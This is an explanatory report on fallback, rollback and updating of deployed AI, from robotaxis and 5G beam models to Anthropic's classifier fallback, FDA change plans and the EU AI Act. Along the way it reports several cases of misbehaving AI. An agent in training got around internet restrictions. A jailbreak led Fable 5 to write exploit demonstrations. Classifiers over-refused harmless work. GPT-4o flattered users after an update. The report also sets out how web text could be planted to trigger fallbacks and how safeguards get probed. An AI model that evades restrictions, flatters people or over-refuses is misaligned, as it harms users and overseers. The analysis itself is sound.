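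Malfunctions, as well as power cuts, can make robotaxis stop in unsafe ways. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that a malfunction in Wuhan stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road. It also cites contractors for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, who said the company's software sometimes shut down and caused a sudden stop. Operators therefore have to test the stopping procedure as carefully as the driving. In the same article, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety puts Waymo's crashes at roughly 65% fewer than those of human drivers, so these stops don't show that robotaxis are more dangerous overall.

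### How delay reduces the value of a correction

A correct decision to fall back can still come too late. In the rover example, if the command to brake arrives half a second late and the AI keeps accelerating in the meantime, the rover needs 6.57 metres to stop instead of 2.87. A decision module that ignored the delay would switch when the rover could no longer stop in time.

In Kumar's simulation of a radio cell, a short delay made automatic rollback almost useless. Kumar ran each of the 150 candidate controllers 20 times and used the same random noise for every method, so that luck would not favour one of them. Without delay, rollback reduced the average shortfall in service by 56%, and gradually blending the two controllers' outputs reduced it by 84%. With a delay of five control steps, rollback reduced it by 2% and blending by 26%. Blending reduced it by 12% at ten steps and 6% at 40.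 With delays of eight steps or more, blending had no detectable advantage over no correction once the initial disturbance had passed. Kumar suggests that the remaining benefit came from protection early in the disturbance.

Blending probably tolerates delay better because the trusted controller already has some control before the corrective command arrives. But it works only where a mixture of two outputs makes sense. A controller can set a power level halfway between two proposals, whereas averaging beams 37 and 41 gives beam 39, which may point at a wall.

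The simulation is a surrogate model of a single cell with two state variables, and its steps don't correspond to milliseconds. Kumar also chose controllers of widely varying quality, so correction may help less with controllers that have passed careful tests. In the simulation, the two methods became less useful at different rates as the delay grew, so a team should measure its own delay before choosing between them.

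### Local control and regular practice

Kumar recommends that each device keep a non-AI fallback it can start by itself if messages stop arriving. Under 3GPP's Release 19 rules, by contrast, the phone waits for the base station's command, which may not get through if a bad beam has weakened the connection.

A timeout could deal with this. Suppose the base station sends a short confirmation every tenth of a second and 1% of these messages get lost at random. If the phone falls back after two missing messages in a row, it will do so unnecessarily about every 17 minutes. Waiting for three reduces this to about once in 28 hours and delays fallback by only another tenth of a second. Real losses often come in bursts, so the phone would probably have to wait longer.

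The fallback also has to keep working when the AI fails. Sha says engineers should verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the designers planned for. A backup that shares memory with a crashed program, or waits for that program to release a sensor, may fail along with it.

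Regular use can reveal such problems. The beam model's checks already provide this use, because every twentieth prediction involves a full sweep. A backup that normally stays idle needs deliberate tests. Suppose it develops a hidden fault once every 1,000 days on average, and engineers repair any fault they find in a test. The backup will be out of order about 1.5% of the time if they test it every 30 days, compared with about 16% if they test it once a year.

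Foo describes Telelab, a web-based laboratory where people could upload control software for a real pendulum, including software with deliberate bugs. The system had to detect the poor control and take over before the pendulum fell. Tests like this cover the whole handover, including fault detection, not just the backup. A fleet operator would also need to test many fallbacks at once, like those the San Francisco blackout caused.

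### Forged and blocked commands

An attacker could misuse fallback commands, and Kumar points out that the harm depends on the command. A forged order to fall back would deprive the phone of the AI's benefits but leave it with a working procedure. A forged order to switch models could select a poor one or, if the model is split between the phone and base station, leave them with halves that don't match. An attacker could cause similar harm by recording a genuine command and resending it later, so each command needs something that shows it is new.

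The attacker may be able to stop the model without forging a command. If false measurements indicate that the model has failed, the base station will send a genuine order to stop it. The monitoring reports therefore need protection as well as the commands.

5G protects its slower configuration messages against alteration, but Kumar notes that the standard doesn't protect the lower layers of the radio protocol in this way. Short commands travel fastest through these layers, and 3GPP already uses them to activate some kinds of AI report. A fallback command sent through them would need its own protection, which would take up some extra capacity.

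Even if commands are protected against forgery, an attacker can still block a genuine one and leave a bad model in service. A local timeout solves this by making the device fall back when it loses contact for too long, but it also lets anyone who can jam the connection force a fallback. This is usually the lesser harm for a phone, but jamming a fleet of robotaxis whose fallback is to stop in the road could block a city's streets. The cars therefore need a way to clear a junction without outside help.

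### Stopping under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article doesn't define a safe state. If an employer halts a program that ranks job applicants, the remaining applications stay unsorted, and someone has to decide whether the existing rankings still count.

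A stop button also depends on a person noticing the problem and reacting in time. This may be fast enough for a hiring program, but a system that has only a second to recover needs an automatic switch.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but it makes backup plans optional. It also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system is used or what it does, which presumably includes forged stop commands. Neither article sets a maximum time for a fallback or specifies how often anyone must test it.

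These articles don't apply directly to robotaxis, because the Act leaves cars largely to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules.

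## Fallback in language model services

A general AI assistant has no fallback comparable to the full beam sweep, because no older program without AI can draft a contract, explain a blood test and repair code. A shop that uses a chatbot to handle returns can pass customers to its staff, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can't hire enough people to answer them. If the model fails, the provider of such a service has to offer a reduced version or suspend it.

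### Five substitutes

The table lists the main options, starting with the one that changes the least of the service.

| Substitute | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A harmful answer to one request | The user gets no answer, even if the request was harmless |
| Another model | Misuse of an ability that the other model lacks | A worse or slower answer, and a second model to keep running |
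| Fewer tools | Harmful actions, such as deleting files or attacking a website | The model can give advice but can't carry out the work |
| An earlier version | A fault that arrived with the latest version | All users lose the improvements, and old faults return |
| Suspension | Any further harm through the service, even of a kind nobody has identified | All users lose the model, including those who used it safely |

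A refusal is usually worse for the user than an answer from another model, but it comes first because it affects only one request.

The right fallback depends on the fault. Refusal works when a classifier or the model can recognise dangerous requests. It does little against flattery, which can appear in almost any conversation, and OpenAI dealt with that problem in 2025 by restoring an earlier version of the model. Removing tools suits an agent that exceeds its instructions, but it does not prevent dangerous advice. Suspension is the only option that requires no diagnosis, so it gives engineers time to identify the fault, as when OpenAI paused its long-running model in July 2026.

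### How Anthropic hands over a request

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has additional safety classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one), and the development of frontier AI. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, explains what happens when one of them triggers:

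1. A customer's program sends a request to Fable 5 through the API.
2. A classifier flags the request, or flags the answer while the model is writing it, and stops the model.
3. The API returns a normal response, not an error. The response carries a marker that identifies it as a refusal, usually with a category: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's internal reasoning, or other harms.
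4. If the customer has turned on fallback, the API runs the same request on another model. The customer can name up to three models or let Anthropic choose one for each category.
5. The final response names the model that answered and marks the point where it took over.

Anthropic's own apps make the handover automatically by default and notify the user. API customers have to turn the handover on, and until they do, their programs receive only the refusal. Some requests have no recommended substitute, so the refusal stands. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are one example, probably because an older model's reasoning would also help a competitor.

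A refusal can come partway through an answer. If the service is sending the answer to the user as the model writes it, the second model continues from the text already sent. It doesn't receive the first model's internal reasoning, so it may have to repeat that reasoning.

After a handover, the API sends later messages in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. Without this rule, each new message would probably cause another refusal, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation.

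A refusal counts as a successful response, so a team that monitors only error rates will never detect one. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and setting an alert for any gap between the two counts. The fallback setting also doesn't carry over to calls that an agent makes to other models during its work. Fallback doesn't protect against outages either. If Fable 5 is overloaded, the API returns an error and does not try the second model.

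The second model also needs enough capacity. Suppose a company has 20 fallbacks a minute and a limit of 30 requests a minute on the second model. If a stricter classifier raises the number of fallbacks to 60, half of them will end in a refusal.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A user can therefore trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. In principle, someone could put alarming text on a web page to switch other people's assistants to a weaker model, much as an attacker could send a phone a forged fallback command.

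### How often the classifiers trigger

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless. The switching rule for fallback supports this caution, because missing even one dangerous request could help someone make a biological weapon.

At launch, Anthropic reported that fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. Independent testers found higher rates on benchmarks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks set by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Most of these were science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 20.9% of attempts fell back.

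These figures are compatible because they count different things and describe different users. If 4% of all sessions concerned biology or security and all of them fell back, the average would still be below 5%. Fallback notices might appear every day for a biologist and never for a novelist.

The figures also don't measure false alarms, because Anthropic wanted to catch some of the flagged requests. Tech Jacks Solutions says developers reported false alarms on ordinary server and configuration work, but gives no numbers. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

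By September 2026, Anthropic charged for biology, AI-development and reasoning-extraction refusals that came before any output, because it measured few false alarms in those categories. It did not charge for such refusals in cybersecurity, which suggests that false alarms were more common there.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that a new, much narrower classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests across its products. Anthropic consulted internal and external experts to rewrite the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, then used the rules to create new training data and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms or lab results should now trigger it far less often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable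 for professional biology research and drug development.

If the new classifier still catches everything it should, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's current standard. Anthropic says it verified that harmful and dual-use research requests still generally trigger the classifier, but it gives no detection rate for either version. The reduction therefore measures how much less often users will be interrupted, but not whether dangerous requests now get through more often.

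### The limits that users could not see

Fable 5 originally had no fallback for requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. According to the first version of the system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the model would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective at that work. Anthropic's methods included changing the prompt, adjusting a small share of the model's parameters, and using steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

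Users would get no notice of Anthropic's capability limits on Claude Fable 5, and researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), a Fortune article, reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic soon apologised and replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

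Some accounts describe the original policy differently. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that before 11 June the classifier silently weakened answers to flagged queries in general, with no signal on the API. WinBuzzer describes the hidden safeguard as a measure against distillation. Fortune reports more narrowly that users could see the redirects for cybersecurity and biology, and that only the limits on AI development were hidden.

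Anthropic's documents support Fortune's account. In its launch announcement, the company promised to tell users whenever a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation fell back to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's statement on the change, in which it promised to make the AI-development safeguards visible in the same way as those for cyber and biology. An earlier post by Willison quotes the original system card, where Anthropic contrasted the hidden limits with its visible interventions in the other areas, including distillation.

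Anthropic had hidden the limits because visible safeguards are easier to probe. If users get a notice whenever a classifier triggers, an attacker can reword a request until the notice disappears. A visible safeguard therefore has to be more robust and takes longer to build. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could target a narrower set of requests, so the company could release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

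But if the limits are hidden, users can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. An engineer might spend a week on a poor design, or a researcher might publish a misleading measurement of what Fable 5 can do. If the service had openly refused, either could have used another tool. Hidden limits also make false alarms harder to find, because people rarely complain about a safeguard if they don't know it has affected them.

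Anthropic had announced the policy in its system card, but that did not help users decide whether to trust a particular answer. The case for disclosure seems stronger here. A company able to build a frontier model could look for hidden limits by comparing Fable 5's answers with other models', so the secrecy would probably have worked best against smaller users less able to check.

Disclosure still leaves the problem of users probing the safeguards. In June, Anthropic did not charge for requests refused before the model produced any output. By September it charged for these refusals in three categories, including AI development, partly to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge is only a mild deterrent for short requests, because at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 probes of 400 tokens each would cost $40.

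Weakening a model while it runs can also have side effects. According to the system card, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic describes as apparent distress in the model. Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, people still disagreed about whether it should restrict this work at all. Willison would prefer the company to drop the category. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the restriction as legitimate, even if Anthropic's motives were partly competitive, but calls hiding it a serious mistake.

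### OpenAI's routing and its pause on tools

Anthropic's fallback usually sends a risky request to a less capable model. OpenAI instead announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) that ChatGPT would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI said its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

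The two approaches address different dangers. Someone planning a cyberattack should get less help, while someone in distress needs a more careful answer, even if it takes longer.

Some users objected when they noticed that ChatGPT had replaced their chosen model, GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked. This is less open than Anthropic's automatic notice, because users must suspect a switch before they think to ask.

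In September 2026, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Press reports presented this mainly as a pause in training, and it is unclear from the wording how far it applied to customers. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press. It apparently had not announced an end to the pause by 7 October.

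Without tools, a model can't run code or search for current information. A chatbot can still do much of its work without them, but disabling an agent's tools is close to suspending the agent entirely.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after their release, because of a US government order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

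The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a prompting technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even the older Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

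Anthropic regarded the jailbreak as minor. It had set its classifiers to block some low-risk requests as a safety margin, and it said the technique had bypassed the block only on those requests. It argued that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a model from hundreds of millions of people. Before launch, outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. However, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had made progress towards one in a short test. The comparison with other models also comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result. The company said the government had given no specific details of its concern in its letter.

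The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, as *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reports. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

A customer whose product worked only with Fable 5 lost access to the model on a Friday evening and waited 19 days to regain it. A customer that had already tested its product with Opus 4.8 could switch to that model. Anthropic's automatic fallback would probably not have helped, because only a classifier's decision triggers it.

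### Whether the substitute is safer

When the new classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique, it sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities, so the user may still get much the same help unless that model's own safeguards intervene. Falling back to a weaker model protects only against abilities that the weaker model lacks. The new classifier could still be worthwhile if the technique might later have produced more dangerous results with Fable 5, but Anthropic's tests give no evidence that it would have.

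A substitute model may also need its own safeguards. Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 for dual-use biology requests. Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 for riskier cybersecurity requests, although *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it does so less often than Fable 5. The provider therefore has to assess the substitute separately for each kind of danger.

Two models from the same company may share a fault. In 2025, problems in Anthropic's servers affected several Claude models, so switching between them would not always have restored good answers. If both models flatter users because they were trained similarly, switching won't solve that either. A model from another company is less likely to have the same fault, but using it means sending conversations to a second provider and testing a product that may behave quite differently.

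The substitute model may also be withdrawn, because providers retire old models to free computing capacity. Anthropic's default setting avoids this problem by using whichever model the company currently recommends. A customer who lists specific substitutes gets more predictable behaviour but has to keep the list up to date. The API rejects a request at the start if it would not be valid for every model on the list, so a retired model might block even requests that Fable 5 would have answered itself.

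Fallback also complicates benchmarks, because a score may combine the work of two models. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks. Fable 5 attempts 920 and gets 690 right, while the other 80 fall back to Opus 4.8, which gets 48 right. There are three ways to calculate the score:

| Treatment of the 80 refused tasks | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Count Opus 4.8's answers | 73.8% | The service with fallback turned on |
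| Count them as failures | 69.0% | The service with fallback turned off |
| Leave them out | 75.0% | Fable 5 on the tasks it was allowed to attempt |

Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers in its score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. None of these scores measures how well Fable 5 would have done on the 80 refused tasks.

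The Terminal-Bench results show that a mixed score can be hard to interpret. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. If the 20.9% of attempts that fell back had been typical of the whole benchmark, combining the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 scores in proportion would have given Fable 5 about 86.9%. The shortfall could be due to chance, since a score based on a few hundred attempts can easily be off by a point or two. But the fallbacks may have occurred on tasks where Opus 4.8 was especially weak, or the handover may have disrupted work in progress.

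UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes how its evaluation software, Inspect, handles fallbacks. Inspect records which model produced each response and counts the fallbacks for each test item. Without a fallback, a refusal typically scores zero, the same as a failure. Testers can have Inspect report refusals as errors instead. The difference matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a zero could mean that the model can't do the task or that a classifier stopped it from trying.

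## Updating a model in service

Fallback and rollback limit the harm from a fault but do not improve the model. Improving it requires an update, which replaces a version whose weaknesses the operator knows with one that has no track record in service.

### Four kinds of change

| Change | What engineers alter | Beam model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter update | The current weights, by training them further | Further training on sweeps from one street | Further training on examples of honest criticism |
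| Retraining | The weights, by training the same design again on a newer dataset | Training again on this year's sweeps | Training again with more recent text |
| Replacement | The model itself, often including its structure | A larger model that also uses the phone's speed | A new model generation |
| Change outside the weights | Prompts, thresholds, input code or serving software | A correction to how the phone measures signal strength | An edited system prompt |

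A parameter update can be quick. Huang and colleagues propose making small adjustments to the weights close to the radio, to complement retraining, which usually happens offline and takes longer. But training a model further on one kind of example can make it worse at others. Suppose the beam model is right 50% of the time in the street with the new building and 85% elsewhere, and the street accounts for 5% of predictions. An update raises accuracy to 84% in the street but lowers it to 81% elsewhere. Although the street's users benefit, overall accuracy falls from 83.3% to 81.2%.

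Retraining on a full mix of old and new examples reduces this risk but takes more time and computing power. Kontes and colleagues note that either kind of training uses a lot of energy if done on a phone. Replacing the model can bring the largest improvement, but the new model may make mistakes that the old tests were not designed to find.

Changes that don't alter a model's weights are often the fastest to make and reverse, but they need testing too, as the faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025 showed.

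### What triggers an update

A team can update on a schedule, after an alarm, or when it has collected enough new data.

Updating on a schedule makes it easy to plan tests and staff time, but the team may release a new version when nothing was wrong with the old one. If each release has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, monthly releases have a 22% chance of introducing at least one in a year, and weekly releases have a 65% chance. A schedule can also be too slow, because if something changes the day after a release, the team may not respond until the next one.

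According to Kontes and colleagues, a detected drop in performance is the usual reason to collect new data and retrain. Waiting for such an alarm limits the work to models that seem to need it, but the team may retrain before it has found the cause. If the cause is a faulty receiver, for example, the new model will fit the fault and get worse once someone repairs the receiver.

Waiting for a certain amount of new data ensures there is something to learn from, but some kinds of data arrive sooner than others. In the loan example, defaults were overrepresented among the first loans to settle, so a bank that retrained on those loans would produce a model that greatly overestimates borrowers' risk.

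These risks are smaller if the trigger only starts work on a candidate version. The team can then compare the candidate with the current model and keep the current one if the candidate isn't clearly better.

### Testing before activation or monitoring afterwards

A phone passes conformance tests before it goes on sale, but its maker may later change the AI model inside it. The test results then apply to a model the phone no longer uses. In early 2025, the 3GPP group that sets radio performance requirements discussed two options for dealing with this (*Status Report to TSG*, 2025).

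Pre-activation testing validates the changed function, taking the phone's hardware into account, before phones already in use activate it. The other option has no separate test. The network monitors the new version in service and can switch it off or fall back if it performs badly. 3GPP might then set requirements for how accurately phones report the monitoring data.

Testing each version before release protects users from a bad one, and the laboratory can use the same conditions every time. But if each test took two days, a maker with 30 types of phone and four updates a year would need 240 days of laboratory time annually, and it might respond by releasing fixes less often. One suggestion is to record the input data during the original conformance test and reuse them for later versions. This would save laboratory time, but the recording would contain only the conditions of the original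 test, and the maker may be updating the model because conditions have changed.

Monitoring tests the model where people use it. The delegates questioned whether monitoring could isolate the performance of one model, since interference, scheduling and other AI models also affect the results. They also asked whether figures from different phones would be comparable. If the network manages AI by functionality rather than by individual model, it may receive no indication that a phone has a new version. Monitoring can detect a bad version only after it has reached some users, although a staged release would limit how many.

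One idea for combining the two was to require tests only for major changes. This seems sensible for fine-tuning that barely affects performance. But someone has to decide which changes are major before testing them, and the maker has an interest in calling its own changes minor. How much the weights change is a poor guide, because a small change can greatly alter the output for some inputs.

As of March 2025, 3GPP had not chosen between the options. Huang and colleagues report that work on conformance tests for Release 19 phones continues through 2026.

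### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises AI programs that count as medical devices, can approve specific future changes along with the device itself. The manufacturer requests this approval through a predetermined change control plan. Otherwise, it must generally apply again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, explains what a plan should contain.

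A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change, including whether software will make it automatically and whether it will be the same at every hospital. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and deliver the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce those risks.

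Under a suitable plan, the maker of a program that looks for lung disease in chest scans could retrain it on new scans of the same kind, make it work with another brand of scanner, or add the patient's age as an input. The maker could also improve the program for a particular group of patients within the population the FDA had already authorised. But it could not use the plan to make the program recommend treatment, because changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

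The protocol also states what will trigger retraining, such as drift or a set amount of new data, and what results the new version must achieve. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest modified version. The comparison with the original prevents a gradual decline. If each version were compared only with the last and could be up to two percentage points less accurate, five updates could reduce accuracy by ten points even though each one passed.

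If a version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave the change out. It may test again if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan, for instance because some image files were damaged. This exception needs care because retesting gives a bad version more chances to pass. If a bad version has a 20% chance of passing any one test, and each attempt uses new cases, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

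The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may break the law. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. The FDA also recommends telling users that a device has a plan and what each update changed, for example in a version history.

### An update to a lung-disease program

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Its first version used only CT scans. The second added a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If these extra data are missing, the program falls back to the first version.

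*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions of a diagnostic system on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version detected 44.6% of these cases, up from 41.0% with the old one, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the patients without it, up from 86.6%.

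The change plan required the new version to be non-inferior, meaning that the test had to rule out a loss of more than ten percentage points on either measure. Detection was 3.6 points higher with the new version, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The new version therefore passed easily, and it also met the original device's minimum standards of detection above 30% and correct negative results above 80%.

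Passing does not show that the new version is better. The published percentages imply that the two versions disagreed about ten patients, and that the new one was right about eight of them. If neither version were better, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time.

The ten-point margin is also generous when the old version detects only 41% of cases. With the same statistical uncertainty, a new version that detected about five percentage points fewer could have passed this comparison. Each version detected only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well. Staff of the company that makes Fibresolve co-wrote the study.

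Still, the comparison was fair for its purpose. Both versions were tested on the same patients, none of whom were in the training data, and the company had set the margin in advance. Keeping the first version as a fallback also means the doctor still gets a result when a breathing test is missing.

### How often manufacturers use change plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found change plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. The FDA finalised its guidance only that December, so the share may have risen since. The figure counts plans rather than updates, and some manufacturers may never use theirs.

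Most medical AI probably still changes little after authorisation. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for managing such updates, describes marketed devices as generally locked. It also notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that isn't a reportable event. Patients may therefore depend on the manufacturer's own monitoring to detect when a model needs updating.

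Plans are also limited to changes that the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and developers of novel AI often can't foresee them. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* emphasises this limitation in its discussion of European law. A plan to retrain on new scans is of little use if the problem turns out to require a different kind of model.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

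Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to Recital 128, this includes a change of purpose and any change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture.

Under the Act, a change to a system that continues to learn in service does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and the original assessment covered it. This exception resembles an FDA change plan, but the Act gives much less detail. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely the provider has to describe future changes.

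*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies the Act's rules to a program that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs.

| Change to the program | Does it need a new assessment? |
|---|---|
| The employer also uses it for promotions, with staff records and video analysis | Probably, unless the first assessment covered this |
| The employer extends it to every job it advertises | Unclear, because it affects more people but works as before |
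| The employer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Unclear, because accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| The employer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Unclear, because the risks may change even though the code does not |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |

An employer that substantially modifies an AI system may become its provider and take on the provider's duties. A small firm could do this without realising it, simply by using the settings the vendor supplied.

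CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but lets customers make more changes later, while a narrow one is less work for the provider but leaves more of the reassessment to others. CERRE's work received support from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how strictly the EU applies these rules, although the paper states that its conclusions are independent.

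Assessing each system separately can also miss a risk. In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital uses one program to rate the risk of an operation, and passes the rating to programs that advise on anaesthesia and watch for complications. The maker of the first program retrains it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients but changes which patients it rates as "high risk". The complications program, which sets its alarm levels by that rating, may get worse although it has not changed. The hospital would have to test the programs together to find out.

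As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. A separate proposal would add change plans to the EU's medical device law.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable approval procedure, so the provider usually decides by itself whether an update is good enough. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong with an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

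OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Engineers typically tested many small changes to the training process separately and then combined them. In this case, the changes included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

During training, a reward signal scores the model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI uses several signals, and their relative weights shape the result. Suppose an honest criticism of a business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while warm praise scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the criticism scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 50%, the praise scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65.

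OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of each change.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its release checks did not include a test for it.

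The company had to decide whether to release the update when its measurements were good but a few experts were uneasy. It released the update and later called that decision wrong. The experts were uneasy about something the measurements didn't cover, so the good scores were hardly evidence against their concerns.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so a great many conversations took place before the rollback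 was complete.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases over such problems even when A/B tests look good and the concern rests on personal judgement. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not actively announced the April update because it expected little to change.

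Letting experts block a release makes sense after this case, but experienced testers may dislike a new version simply because it is unfamiliar, and OpenAI did not say how many doubts would be enough to block a release. A doubt is more useful if it leads to a new measurement. If someone had followed up the comment that the model felt off by giving both versions 200 bad business plans, the difference might well have appeared before the release.

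### How customers can detect a change

A business that builds a product on someone else's model has to deal with updates it did not choose. Many providers let API customers specify a fixed version instead of using a name that always points to the latest one. Customers can then test a new version before moving to it.

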